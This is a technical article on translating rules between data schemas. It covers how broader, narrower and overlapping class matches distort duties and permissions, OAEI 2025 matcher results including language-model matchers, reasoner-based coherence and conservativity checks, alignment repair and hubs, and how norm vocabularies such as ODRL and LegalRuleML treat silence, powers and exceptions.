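Suppose a conference requires authors to register if their paper is accepted, but its new schema has no class for accepted papers. If an engineer uses the broader class "paper", authors whose papers were rejected must register too. If the engineer uses the narrower class "accepted full paper", authors who only had a short paper accepted no longer have to register.

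The class "presented paper" only partly overlaps with the original class. Suppose the conference accepted 100 papers, 10 were withdrawn, and 15 invited papers were presented without review. The translated rule covers 105 papers, close to the original 100, but it drops the duty for the 10 withdrawn papers and adds it for the 15 invited ones.

Mapping a concept to a broader one makes a duty too strict but a permission too lax. For example, if anyone with an accepted paper may attend the dinner, mapping "accepted paper" to "paper" also lets in people whose papers were rejected.

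The effect also depends on where the term appears in the rule. If a rule requires authors to upload a PDF and the engineer maps "PDF" to "file", an author can comply with the translated rule by uploading an empty text file.

| Where the term stands | Broader counterpart | Narrower counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| the cases a duty applies to | duty in too many cases | duty in too few cases |
| the action that fulfils a duty | too easy to fulfil | too hard to fulfil |
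| what a permission covers | allows too much | allows too little |
| what a prohibition covers | forbids too much | forbids too little |
| an exception to a duty | duty in too few cases | duty in too many cases |

A counterpart that only overlaps causes both errors in every row.

An engineer who knows whether the matched class is broader or narrower than the original can at least choose which error to risk. A permission translated to a narrower class allows nothing that the original rule did not, and a duty translated to a broader class still covers everything the original required. The broader duty can also require harmful actions, as when the hospital's translated rule made it destroy staff rosters. If the schema has both a broader and a narrower class, a program can apply the rule to everything in the narrower one and to nothing outside the broader one, and leave the cases in between to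 a person. But if a matcher labels every match "equivalent", the engineer can't tell from the label that there is a choice to make.

### Broader, narrower and overlapping classes

The OAEI added a track on these relations, Beyond Equivalence, in 2025, and its *2026 Campaign* (2026) lists the track again. According to OAEI's *BeyondEquivalence* (2025), five of the track's ten datasets pair standards that companies use to classify products, such as eClass and UNSPSC. The other five are smaller test sets. The table uses the counts and scores that Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues published.

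| Dataset | Correspondences in the reference | Equivalent | Overlapping | Best F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPC–UNSPSC | 19,620 | 1% | 90% | 0.6% |
| GPC–UNSPSC+ | 28,580 | 1% | 83% | 0.4% |
| ETIM–eClass | 3,678 | 64% | 8% | 44.1% |
| eClass–UNSPSC | 57,786 | 0.6% | 96% | 0.2% |
| eClass–GPC | 12,895 | 2% | 85% | 0.4% |
| Web | 230 | 76% | none | 51.5% |
| Diseases | 354 | 89% | none | 60.6% |
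| Text | 762 | 9% | none | 12.6% |
| Groceries | 156 | 19% | none | 20.1% |
| Literature | 82 | 15% | none | 23.7% |

Across the five industrial datasets, 88% of the correspondences are overlaps and only 3% are equivalences. On average, each GPC class overlaps with about 15 UNSPSC classes. A safety rule about one GPC class would therefore have to cover parts of many UNSPSC classes, and UNSPSC may have no terms for those parts.

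LogMap-Bio, a version of LogMap, had the best average F-measure over all ten datasets, at 19.3%. The organisers suggest that the industrial scores are low because equivalences are scarce, and OAEI's *Overview & Interpretation* adds that most of the matchers have limited support for any other relation. The literature dataset fits this explanation, since 12 of its 82 correspondences are equivalences and all five matchers found 11 of the 82.

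But the matchers also missed many equivalences. Based on the published counts, a program that found every equivalence and nothing else would have averaged about 34%. Judging by its scores, LogMap proposed 102 matches on GPC–UNSPSC and got 25 right, although the reference contains 255 equivalences.

MDMapper is the exception among the matchers. It compares the classes' attributes and their places in the hierarchy, and proposes broader, narrower and overlapping matches. *MDMapper Results for OAEI 2025* (Liu, Hansen and Grode, 2025) reports that MDMapper came first on all five industrial datasets. However, its average F-measure on them was only 9.1%. Liu and Hansen also help organise the track, so their matcher may have had an advantage on this kind of data.

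Language models do not obviously solve the problem. Qiang and colleagues write that when two concepts are very similar, Agent-OM could classify them as equivalent or classify either one as narrower than the other, and has no way to decide. They also found that Llama 3 8B may treat "A is a subclass of B" and "B is a subclass of A" as contradictory, although together they mean A and B are equivalent. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* reports that the GPT-4 prompts failed on broader and narrower matches in the experiment with the EuroVoc and TESEO thesauri.

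### A score that gives partial credit

The ordinary F-measure gives no credit for a match that is nearly right, so the organisers also used a score called isAmong. For each class, isAmong takes the set of classes in the other ontology that together cover it according to the matcher's alignment, and compares that set with the one implied by the reference alignment. It then averages the results over the classes of both ontologies.

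Suppose that in the reference, "organic dairy" is narrower than "dairy", which the other ontology divides into milk, yoghurt, cheese and butter. These four classes are the reference set. If a matcher labels organic dairy as equivalent to milk, the matcher's set contains only milk. Its precision is 1, because milk is in the reference set, and its recall is 1/4, which gives an F-measure of 0.4.

Even with partial credit, no matcher averaged more than 12.7% on the industrial datasets. MDMapper reached that figure mainly because of ETIM–eClass, where most correspondences are equivalences. It averaged 6% on the other four. LogMap had the best average across all ten datasets, 19.6%.

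A high isAmong score would not guarantee a safe translation either. If a matcher declared organic dairy equivalent to dairy, its set for organic dairy would match the reference set, so it would get a full score for that class. But after translation, a duty to label organic dairy would apply to all dairy.

### Concepts that match only in combination

Complex correspondences are hard to find partly because there are so many candidates. In an ontology with 100 classes and 50 properties, a concept could match any of 100 single classes. It could also match any of 100 × 50 × 100 = 500,000 combinations of the form used in the accepted-paper example, "a member of class A with property B, whose value is in class C".

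The OAEI's complex track includes a Conference dataset with three pairs of ontologies. Three experts wrote its reference alignment and four assessed it, according to OAEI (2025). Matcha was the only program to take part in 2025, and none of its complex correspondences was correct, partly because it combined classes directly with properties, which the track's required language does not allow. This is like writing "paper and has-decision" without stating what the decision must be.

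The organisers also computed two scores based on edit distance, which measures how many changes would turn a matcher's expression into the reference. One treats the expressions as graphs and the other as trees, and their results can differ greatly. On one pair of conference ontologies, Matcha's F-measure was 0.591 with graphs and 0 with trees. The graph score includes simple one-to-one matches and ignores which relation the matcher proposed. OAEI suggests that Matcha scored well with graphs because it proposed more simple matches than other matchers. AROA, a matcher from 2020, had the highest tree score on any dataset, at 0.388.

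A program can get a high edit-distance score even when few of its expressions are right. For three biomedical ontologies, the organisers also counted how often Matcha chose exactly the right set of classes, whether or not it combined them correctly. Its edit-distance score was highest for the ontology of worm traits, at 0.554, but it chose exactly the right classes there in only 56 of 962 cases, or 6%.

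### Language models and complex correspondences

*CMOMgen* (Silva, Faria and Pesquita, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to write definitions of biomedical concepts with terms from several other ontologies. For example, the reference definition of "decreased circulating cortisol level" is, roughly, an abnormally low amount of cortisol in the blood. Its program picks classes that seem relevant, finds existing definitions that draw on the same ontologies, and gives both to the model.

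| F-measure, graph edit distance | Human traits | Mammal traits | Worm traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| bare request | 0.207 | 0.198 | 0.201 |
| with chosen classes only | 0.265 | 0.278 | 0.250 |
| with example definitions only | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.731 |
| with both | 0.633 | 0.664 | 0.687 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples, which show the model what form a definition should take. Someone translating a rule between two new schemas would probably have no such examples.

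The score is also lenient about the errors that matter most for norms. If the model uses an unrelated class, the penalty is 0.7. If it uses the direct parent or child of the right class, the penalty is 0.7 × n/N, where n is the number of direct neighbours of the class it used and N is the number of classes in all the target ontologies. With 10 neighbours and 100,000 classes, that is 0.00007. This reasonably measures the work needed to correct the definition, because an expert would check the neighbouring classes first. But mapping "patient record" to "file" is an error of this kind, and it changed what the hospital had to destroy.

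An expert's grades give a better idea of how many definitions were completely right. The expert graded definitions of 50 concepts outside the reference and gave 46% of them top marks. The researchers had picked these concepts because the chosen classes fitted their names especially well.

Santos Sousa and colleagues tested six open models with up to 14 billion parameters on five datasets from the complex track. They gave the models short extracts from the ontologies that were certain to contain the right terms, so the models had little searching to do. Qwen3-14B had the best F-measures for complex correspondences on four of the datasets, but these were only 0.12 to 0.28. On the Conference dataset, it scored 0.55 for simple correspondences and 0.24 for complex ones. On the fifth, CANARD, an older program without a language model, scored 0.34 and beat all six models.

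They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on artificial examples. Because finding the correspondences between two ontologies is hard, they had another model invent the correspondences first and then write ontologies to fit them. The training raised the small model's F-measure for simple correspondences on Conference from 0.14 to 0.33, but its score for complex ones fell from 0.03 to 0 because the trained model proposed only one-to-one matches.

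More information about the ontologies can help. Amini, Saki Norouzi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Complex Ontology Alignment using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 109 rules that connect two ontologies of ocean science data. One of the rules is:

Award(x) ∧ hasCoPrincipalInvestigator(x, z) ↔ FundingAward(x) ∧ providesAgentRole(x, y) ∧ CoPrincipalInvestigatorRole(y) ∧ performedBy(y, z)

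The first ontology links an award directly to a person, but the second links the award to a role and the role to the person who performs it. When GPT-4 had only the ontology file, it found FundingAward but not the chain through the role. It did much better with descriptions of the ontology's modules, small parts that each cover one main concept. However, the researchers told it which terms from the first ontology belonged together, and a matcher would normally have to work that out.

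There is little evidence from 2026. In the defence test of *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, both models chose correctly for only one of the four classes they had to place in BFO, a very general ontology. They had to choose single classes, not combinations. None of these experiments used a model close to the best available in late 2026, and the best models might do much better.

### Statements that join three or more things

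In the pharmacogenomics track, no matcher aligned any of the statements about drugs, genes and outcomes. OAEI links LogMap's failure to the statements' lack of names. Such statements rarely have names because the web's ontology languages can directly link only two things at a time, so each statement becomes an individual with a separate link to each part. A schema might store a duty in the same way, with links to the person who owes it, the person it benefits and the action.

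A matcher that compared the parts instead of the names would have to handle different levels of detail. One source might mention the gene variant CYP2C9*4 and another only the gene CYP2C9, or one might report bleeding and the other a vascular disorder. The reference therefore distinguishes statements that are identical, equivalent, more specific, more general or just related.

Three matchers stopped with errors, and even the smallest task, with about 5,000 statements, was too large for Matcha. In a trial with just two statements, Matcha's results depended on how the data recorded the links between each statement and its parts. The data normally records each link twice, once in each direction. Matcha no longer matched the statements when the organisers removed one direction, but it still matched them when the organisers removed both directions for one of the statements.

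## What automated reasoners find when ontologies are merged

A set of correspondences can have consequences that people miss when they check each correspondence separately. An engineer can use a reasoner to find many of these consequences before translating a rule. This check needs no reference alignment, so it also works on ontologies that nobody has matched before.

A program rewrites each correspondence as an axiom. "A is equivalent to B" becomes "every A is a B and every B is an A", and "A is narrower than B" becomes "every A is a B". The program then combines these axioms with both ontologies, and the reasoner works out what follows. The engineer looks for classes that can no longer have members and for new relations between terms from the same ontology.

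### Classes that can no longer have members

Suppose clinics A and B merge their personnel databases. A's ontology has an axiom that every volunteer is staff. B's has an axiom that nobody is both a volunteer and an employee. A matcher proposes two correspondences:

- ⟨A:volunteer, B:volunteer, =⟩
- ⟨A:staff, B:employee, =⟩

By A's axiom, every volunteer is staff, and by the second correspondence, all staff are employees. But by B's axiom, no volunteer is an employee, so there cannot be any volunteers. An alignment that leaves a class with no possible members is incoherent.

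The merged ontology is consistent, meaning that it does not contradict itself, because all its axioms are true if there are no volunteers. A program that checks only for consistency will report no error, and according to *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, this is the check that engineers run in practice.

If clinic A must insure every volunteer, that rule now applies to nobody. Once a clerk enters a real volunteer, the database contradicts itself, so any statement follows from it, including that the clinic must insure its patients' pets.

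### New relations among the old terms

Now suppose A's ontology also has a class of contractors, with no axiom about whether they are staff. B's ontology has an axiom that every agency worker is an employee. The matcher proposes:

- ⟨A:contractor, B:agency worker, =⟩
- ⟨A:staff, B:employee, =⟩

Every contractor is then an agency worker, so an employee, so staff. A's ontology had left that question open. A new relation of this kind, between two terms of the same original ontology, is a conservativity violation. (A merger that is a conservative extension of both ontologies has none.)

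If clinic A lets staff open patient records, contractors can now open them too, even though nobody has edited the rule. A coherence check finds nothing wrong because every class can still have members. A duty on staff to attend fire training would extend to contractors in the same way. The engineer can make such changes easier to spot by adding a class "may open patient records" and an axiom that all staff belong to it. The reasoner's list of new relations will then include "every contractor may open patient records".

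Testing programs usually count only new relations between named classes, so they can miss other changes. Suppose B's axiom covered only agency workers on night shifts, and both ontologies used the same term for night shifts. The merger would imply that A's contractors on night shifts are staff, which would let those contractors open patient records. But the count would be zero because A has no named class for them.

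### Violations in the 2025 campaign

Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report both tests for the seven matchers on the Conference track.

| Matcher | F-measure | Incoherent alignments (of 21) | Conservativity violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.65 | 7 | 111 |
| LogMap | 0.64 | 0 | 21 |
| Matcha | 0.63 | 9 | 90 |
| Agent-OM | 0.61 | 8 | 101 |
| MDMapper | 0.58 | 3 | 81 |
| LogMapLt | 0.56 | 3 | 97 |
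| LSMatch | 0.55 | 0 | 2 |

The F-measures of the top three differ by only 0.02, but ALIN has five times as many conservativity violations as LogMap. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to logical side effects. LogMap has fewer violations because it discards some of its conflicting matches. Agent-OM, which uses a language model, has about as many as the older matchers. LSMatch has hardly any, perhaps because it proposes so few matches (its recall is 0.41), although LogMapLt, a simpler version of LogMap, causes 97 violations with a recall of only 0.47.

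According to OAEI's *Details for the crisp reference alignment evaluation for the Conference track*, the corrected reference alignment causes no violations of either kind, so a matcher that reproduced it exactly would score zero in both columns.

Only four of the eleven matchers produced coherent alignments on Anatomy, and all four are versions of LogMap. Matcha, the most accurate matcher, did not. The damage can be much greater when the ontologies are large. In an older test, according to figures published by the University of Oxford, ServOMap's alignment of two medical vocabularies, SNOMED and NCI, emptied more than 313,000 classes, at least 84% of the total. LogMap's alignment of the same pair emptied at least 17.

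### Deleting matches and weakening them

Repair programs usually look for a small set of correspondences whose removal restores coherence, then delete them. *Ontology Alignment Repair through Modularization and Confidence-Based Heuristics* (Santos, Faria and colleagues, 2015) presents a method that works on modules of the ontologies and uses confidence scores to help choose which correspondences to remove.

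One objection is that a repair program can delete a correspondence that links the right classes but has the wrong relation. In the volunteer example, deleting either match restores coherence. If the matcher gave the two volunteer classes a confidence of 1.0 because their names are identical, and gave staff and employees 0.8, the program would delete the match between staff and employees, and every rule about staff would lose its counterpart. The correct correspondence is ⟨A:staff, B:employee, ≥⟩, which means that every employee is staff but volunteers can be staff without being employees.

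The contractor example needs the opposite correction, ⟨A:staff, B:employee, ≤⟩, so that contractors can be employees without being staff. If the two clinics have both volunteers and contractors, neither correction works, because staff and employees overlap but neither class contains the other.

A repair program can also delete a good match because one of the ontologies has a fault. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* describes an expert's alignment between two British standards, IES, which government bodies use to exchange information, and HQDM, a general data model. When the 13 correspondences became equivalence axioms, the merged ontology was consistent, but 100 IES classes became empty, including those for witnesses and accused people. The merged ontology also had 218 conservativity violations.

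All 100 classes were empty because of one match, between the two standards' classes for event participants. HQDM's own axioms prevent its participant class, and 38 of its other 228 classes, from having any members. A program that deletes conflicting matches would have removed this one, even though it looks sensible.

The paper proposes a method called orientation search, which weakens a match before giving up on it:

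1. Start with "every A is a B", and keep it if the merger passes both tests.
2. If it fails, replace B with its parent class and try again.
3. Once every pair has a link or has run out of parent classes, try adding the reverse, "every B is an A", to each direct link, and keep it if the tests still pass.

This kept all 13 correspondences in some form. Eight remained equivalences (five between classes and three between properties), four became one-way links, and the participant class now links to a broader class. The merged ontology had no newly empty classes and no conservativity violations. LogMap's repair also produced a safe alignment from the expert's correspondences, but kept none of the five equivalences between classes.

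Weakening a link isn't always enough. The study also linked IES to BFO, the very general ontology from the defence test. Linking IES's class of entities to BFO's class of material things emptied 101 IES classes, and weakening this to a one-way link still emptied 100. This is because in IES, a person is everything that happens to them from birth to death, while BFO keeps people separate from what happens to them and allows no overlap. Linking entities to BFO's class of histories instead emptied no classes, but a rule about detaining people would then need rewording, because it would apply to histories, which can't be detained.

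### Thirteen alignments with one standard

In *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, Rovai (2026) tested how much people and programs each contribute to a safe alignment. The study aligned IES with thirteen ontologies, on subjects such as buildings, energy and sensors. The British plan for a "national digital twin", a network of linked computer models, relies on mappings like these, but its roadmap never defines what makes a mapping valid. In the study, a matcher proposed correspondences, and a reviewer read the standards' definitions, then rejected some correspondences and added others. A certification program then adjusted the strength of each correspondence, and a reasoner tested the merged ontologies.

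The certification program compares the broader classes above each matched pair. For a match between a and b, it does the following:

1. It lists the classes above a in the first ontology, and translates those that have a counterpart in the alignment.
2. It lists the classes above b in the second ontology, and keeps those that are a counterpart of something in the alignment.
3. If the two lists are the same, it lets an equivalence stand. If b's list contains everything in a's and more, b is the more specific class, so the program changes "equivalent" to "b is narrower than a". In the reverse case, it changes it to "a is narrower than b". If neither list contains the other, it records only that the classes are related, which adds no axiom.

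In the contractor example, A doesn't place contractors under any broader class, but B classes agency workers as employees, and "employee" is matched to "staff". The program therefore weakens the match between contractors and agency workers to "every agency worker is a contractor". It no longer follows that every contractor is staff, so the violation disappears.

The program never deletes or strengthens a match. If neither class has anything comparable above it, the match keeps its claimed strength, but the program reports that it compared nothing.

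One ontology had no classes in common with IES, which left twelve pairs. Rovai tested each with and without review and certification:

| Alignment | Conservativity violations | Newly empty classes |
|---|---|---|
| matcher's output | 526 | 97 |
| certified only | 0 | 57 |
| reviewed only | 73 | 89 |
| reviewed and certified | 0 | 52 |

With both steps, eleven of the twelve pairs passed both tests.

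The reviewer's 73 violations came from accepting two classes as equivalent when the hierarchies supported only a one-way link, a mistake that is hard to spot from the two definitions. The drop to zero after certification is less surprising, because Rovai designed the program to keep only relations that both hierarchies support. The result is still a useful check, since the reasoner used all of the ontologies' axioms and the certification program didn't.

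Certification cannot catch a homonym like "Element". In IES, almost anything is an element, including a building. In BOT, a small ontology of building layouts, an element is a building component. BOT's buildings, storeys and spaces are all zones, and it has an axiom that nothing is both an element and a zone. The matcher paired the two Element classes because they have the same name, and it also paired the two ontologies' classes for buildings, storeys and spaces. Any building, storey or space then had to be both an element and a zone, so eight classes became empty.

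The certification program ignores axioms about which classes cannot overlap, so it left the match between the two Element classes as an equivalence. It weakened the three good matches instead, after which the BOT classes were no longer empty but five IES classes still were. Clinic A's volunteer class would stay empty for the same reason. The reviewer solved the problem by rejecting the Element match and linking BOT's elements to IES's class of built things.

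The twelfth pair, IES and HQDM, failed with every version of the alignment. After review and certification, this pair accounted for all 52 remaining empty classes. The cause was a match between the two standards' asset classes, because HQDM's asset class is another that its own axioms make impossible to fill. Without that match, no class was newly empty. Rovai concludes that a certification program should refuse any match to a class that is already impossible to fill.

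An alignment can pass both tests without being useful for translating rules. Even an alignment with no correspondences would pass. IES and BFO passed with two correspondences for IES's 511 classes, and one of those was too weak to add an axiom. Certification can also make an alignment less useful, since it weakened 35 of the 94 reviewed correspondences, and a rule translated through a one-way link can end up too broad or too narrow.

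### From pairs to a hub

Aligning every pair of ontologies takes a lot of work. In *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies*, Dilworth, Cotovio and colleagues (2026) ran LogMap on all 1,653 pairs of 58 ontologies and found at least one match in 647 of them. If engineers make one of the 58 a common hub, they need only 57 alignments. To translate a rule between two of the other ontologies, they first translate it into the hub's terms and then into the target ontology's terms.

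Rovai tested this by merging IES with three building ontologies, BOT, Brick and SAREF4BLDG. Each alignment had passed both tests, but combining them in one hub made five Brick classes empty: floors, storeys, basements, parking levels and rooftops.

The cause was a wrong match between two classes called Floor. In IES's building extension, a floor is a structure that people walk on. In Brick, it is a level of a building. The reviewer had accepted the match, and certification had only weakened it to a one-way link. In the hub, the following chain of reasoning then applied:

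- Every Brick floor is an IES floor, which is a built thing, and so a BOT element.
- Every Brick floor is also a storey, and so a BOT zone.
- Nothing is both an element and a zone in BOT, so there are no Brick floors.

The axiom that exposed the mistake is in BOT, so testing IES and Brick alone could not have found it. Until the mistake was found, a rule requiring wardens to inspect every basement would not have applied to any basement.

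Removing the match repaired the hub, which then implied 290 links that nobody had written between the building ontologies. One of these links states that an office in Brick is a space in BOT. Rovai checked a random sample of eight links and found no errors. This is weak evidence that the links are correct, because a sample of eight would contain no errors about 17% of the time even if a fifth of the links were wrong.

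A second hub, with seven ontologies on more general subjects, was inconsistent before Rovai added any correspondences, so no repair to an alignment can fix it. Two of the ontologies, BFO and the Open Energy Ontology, are inconsistent with each other, possibly because the energy ontology contains its own copy of part of BFO. The hub passed both tests when Rovai left out either of these two ontologies.

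Euzenat gives an abstract example of the same problem, with three ontologies and three alignments. Each ontology is consistent when combined with only its own alignments, but the whole network is not. Conservativity can fail in the same way. Suppose three more clinics, C, D and E, have one-way links between their terms:

- every trainee in C is staff in D;
- all staff in D are personnel in E;
- all personnel in E are employees in C.

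Together, the links imply that every trainee in C is an employee in C, although no single link adds a relation among one clinic's own terms. Any permission C gives its employees now also covers its trainees.

A rule can also change gradually over a chain of translations, in steps that each engineer may have thought were small. If "records" in one schema covers less than "files" in the next, and "files" covers less than "documents" in a third, a duty to erase records can become a duty to erase documents.

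One-way links to a hub often fail to connect the ontologies to each other. If contractors in one ontology and nurses in another are both narrower than the hub's class of workers, nothing follows about whether contractors are nurses. When Rovai left the Open Energy Ontology out of the second hub, the remaining 18 correspondences implied no links between classes of the six other ontologies. The hub was coherent and conservative, but a rule could not have been translated from one of the six to another through equivalent classes.

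An engineer who sends a rule through several ontologies should therefore test the whole network and repeat the test whenever someone adds an alignment. This is practical on the scale of Rovai's study, where most tests took seconds and the slowest hub took about seven and a half minutes.

### Wrong matches that pass both tests

A reasoner can find a mistake only if the mistake conflicts with an axiom or adds a relation. In IES, an event lasts for some time and has participants. In HQDM, an event is an instant with no participants, and the closest class to an IES event is "activity". The certified alignment in Rovai's study nevertheless treats the two event classes as equivalent, and checks for conflicts and added relations do not detect the mistake. A rule to record the name of everyone who takes part in an event would keep its wording in HQDM but apply to nobody.

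Orientation search avoided this mistake only because the expert who wrote the original alignment had already paired IES events with HQDM activities. LogMap and both language models in that study accepted the wrong match.

The tests are weaker when the ontologies have few axioms. IES and three of the thirteen ontologies Rovai aligned with it have no axioms stating that two classes cannot overlap, so a coherence test on IES and any of those three could hardly fail. BOT has only 8 classes but 18 such axioms, which exposed both the "Element" and the "Floor" mistakes. An engineer who wants a reasoner to protect a rule could therefore start by adding axioms stating what the rule's terms exclude, for example that no staff roster is a patient record.

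## How duties, permissions and value terms go wrong between schemas

The wrong matches described so far have been between classes of things, such as records, staff and floors. A rule also contains words like "must", "may" and "unless", and two schemas can treat those words differently even when they describe the same things in the same way. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* points out that no benchmark exists for matching formalisations of legal norms, so we don't know how often this happens. The evidence in this section comes from published vocabularies, attempts to map them to each other, and worked cases.

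### Five vocabularies for norms

| Vocabulary | Main use | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| LegalRuleML | exchanging formal versions of laws and contracts | obligations, permissions, prohibitions, rights, definitions, exceptions and priorities |
| ODRL | licences and data-sharing policies | permissions, prohibitions and duties to perform an action on an asset |
| Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) | describing the use of personal data | types of data, processing, purposes, legal grounds |
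| LKIF Core | general legal knowledge | norms, actions, agents, time, place |
| UFO-L | analysing legal relations | rights, duties, liberties, powers, immunities and their counterparts |

*Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning (extended version)* (Steen and Fuenmayor, 2022) explains that LegalRuleML deliberately leaves open which logic its rules belong to. NEMO, the Brazilian research group behind the legal ontology UFO-L, argues that other approaches often leave out power and legal liberty. LKIF Core, which dates from 2007, accompanied a format for converting between legal knowledge bases. Küçük and Can (2025) report in *Computational Law*, a review of the field, that reusing legal ontologies is still an open problem.

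Few mappings between these vocabularies have been published. In *DPCL*, Sileno, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2022) found no shared basis even for comparing them. The mapping between DPV and ODRL is one of the easier ones, because DPV supplies the terms and ODRL supplies the rules. In *Mapping from DPV to ODRL*, Esteves and Pandit describe it as a work in progress. W3C's *Guide for using DPV with ODRL* lists which slot in a rule each DPV term can fill, such as the party, the action or the asset.

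Mapping two ontologies is harder when both contain norms. In UFO-L, a duty is a feature of a particular person and depends on a relation with someone else. Another approach treats a norm as a kind of description. Weigand and Johannesson (2024) try to reconcile the two approaches because they seem incompatible. An engineer who mapped "duty" in one ontology to "duty" in the other would be equating a feature of a person with a description.

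### Silence

An ODRL policy can leave an action neither permitted nor prohibited. For example, a museum's policy might permit students to view a scan and forbid them to sell it, but not cover copying it. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth write in *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2* that the language has no way to state how to fill such gaps.

| How the schema treats gaps | Verdict on copying |
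|---|---|
| open default: anything not forbidden is permitted | permitted |
| closed default: anything not permitted is forbidden | forbidden |
| no default: silence is no information | no verdict |

If the museum intended an open default, the student loses a permission in both other schemas. A program that gets no verdict must still allow the copy, block it or ask someone. Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues propose a check in *Formal Semantics and Foundational Grounding for Comparable ODRL Policies in Dataspace* that can return a third result, "unknown", when one policy restricts something that the other leaves open. The program can then postpone the data exchange.

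Two schemas can disagree even if both have closed defaults. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Bob has an obligation to read a book by a certain time, but the policy's only permission is for Alice to print a picture. Bob fulfils his obligation by reading the book in time, but he violates the policy because nothing permits him to read it. He would also have violated the policy by not reading it, since he would have broken his obligation. In Bonatti and colleagues' version of ODRL, an action that fulfils an obligation needs no separate permission, so Bob complies by reading the book.

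Salas and colleagues can imitate an open default by adding a permission for every action. But prohibitions always override permissions in their semantics, so they can't then express "nobody may print, except Alice". ODRL has a setting that makes permissions override prohibitions instead, but the permission for every action would then cancel every prohibition.

Some logics define an action as permitted if no obligation to refrain from it follows. In *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, Governatori (2024) showed that three standard ways of reasoning with conclusions that can be withdrawn cannot capture this kind of permission when obligations conflict.

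Adding a field for the default would fix the translation if the museum had a default in mind. If nobody there had thought about copying, someone now has to decide whether to allow it.

### Powers

In 1913, the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld argued that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) summarises the four kinds of right he distinguished, each with a counterpart for the other party.

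| Ann has | Ben has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a claim | a duty | Ben must repay Ann's loan |
| a privilege | no claim | Ann may sell her car, and Ben can't demand that she keep it |
| a power | a liability | Ann can end Ben's lease |
| an immunity | no power | Ben can't end Ann's lease |

Claims and privileges concern what people must or may do, while powers and immunities concern who can change those claims and privileges. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) credits Hohfeld with the insight that duties and permissions alone cannot express the legal relations between people.

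ODRL uses the word "duty" for something that can be a power. Suppose a policy permits company Y to use a dataset, with a "duty" to pay €500. Kebede, Sileno and van Engers (2020), in *A critical reflection on ODRL*, point out that the company has a choice. By paying, it gains the permission, so in Hohfeld's terms it has a power. An engineer who takes the word literally will get the rule wrong:

- Original: pay(Y) → P use(Y)
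- Translation: O pay(Y) ∧ P use(Y)

If the company neither pays nor uses the data, it owes €500 under the translation, though it has broken no rule in the original. The translation also permits the company to use the data without paying, which the original does not. W3C's *Formal semantics*, a draft by the ODRL community, lists four meanings of an ODRL duty: an obligation, a condition, a consequence or a remedy. The engineer has to work out which one applies in each case.

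A power can also turn into a permission. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) models a broker who sells goods for their owner. If the broker goes bankrupt, the power to sell lapses, but the broker can still physically hand the goods to a customer. Suppose the target schema cannot represent powers, so an engineer translates "a bankrupt broker has no power to sell" as "a bankrupt broker may not sell". If the broker sells a watch anyway, the original rule implies that the buyer does not become its owner (leaving aside laws that protect honest buyers), while the translation implies only that the broker did something wrong.

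The opposite mistake is to infer that someone without permission has no power. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), about the language eFLINT, warns against this inference. For example, if a manager tells an employee not to sign contracts, a contract the employee signs anyway could still bind the company.

Some powers are easy to overlook because programs exercise them automatically. In a library example from Sileno and colleagues, a borrower who returns a book late violates a duty, and the library may then impose a fine. In their second version, the library must first declare the violation. If the librarian decides to ignore a book that is a day late, the library may fine the borrower in the first version but not in the second. Mustafa, Lange and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does ODRL Mean?* that existing ODRL programs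 leave the authority to declare a violation implicit. Their mapping from ODRL to UFO-L makes this authority an explicit power and extends the coverage from two legal positions to eight.

A list of current duties cannot replace a record of powers, because it leaves out the duties that someone could create later. According to *Legal powers, subjections, disabilities and immunities* (2023), some powers are primitive, and people generate other legal relations by exercising them. Kebede and colleagues found that ODRL cannot express that a right has been revoked. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital's permission to use the data stays in force under an ODRL policy until someone edits the policy.

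Richer languages fix most of this. UFO-L and eFLINT have terms for powers, and *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) presents a logic that can express both powers and duties that persist over time. But if the original policy doesn't state who can declare a violation, the translator still has to find out or choose.

### Exceptions and priorities

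Lam and Hashmi (2017), in *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, give three rules for a shop:

1. Special orders get no discount.
2. Premium customers get a discount, even on special orders.
3. Goods in a promotion get no discount, even for premium customers.

When rules are defeasible, a program withdraws a rule's conclusion if a stronger rule applies, whereas in classical logic new facts never remove a conclusion. For example, one rule may give premium customers a discount and a weaker rule may deny discounts on special orders. A premium customer who places a special order then gets the discount. If an engineer copies the rules as plain "if–then" statements and leaves out the priorities, they imply that the customer both gets the discount and doesn't.

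The engineer can move the exceptions into the conditions:

- special ∧ ¬premium → ¬discount
- premium ∧ ¬promotion → discount
- promotion → ¬discount

This removes the contradiction, but it gives the same verdicts only if the database also records what is not the case. Suppose a premium customer orders a printer, and the database has no entry about whether the printer is in a promotion. Under the defeasible rules, the customer gets the discount because nothing indicates a promotion, but under the classical rules, the customer doesn't get it until someone records that there is no promotion.

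Steen and Fuenmayor's translation of LegalRuleML for theorem provers does not yet carry over exceptions or the strengths of rules. Lam and Hashmi avoid the problem by translating LegalRuleML into a defeasible logic. In ODRL, prohibitions often serve as exceptions to permissions. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (Salas and Pareti, 2026) shows how to rewrite such policies using only permissions without changing any verdict, but the method doesn't work for obligations.

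ODRL handles other conflicts with one setting for a whole policy: permissions override prohibitions, prohibitions override permissions, or a conflict makes the policy invalid. Kebede and colleagues give the example of a ban on sharing data outside the EU, with an exception for emergencies in countries that have an agreement with the EU. The exception works if permissions override prohibitions. But if the same policy also lets staff share the data and forbids anyone to share it during an embargo, that setting lets staff share it during the embargo. Lawyers instead use principles such as preferring the more specific rule, the later one or the one from a higher authority, which ODRL has no general way to state.

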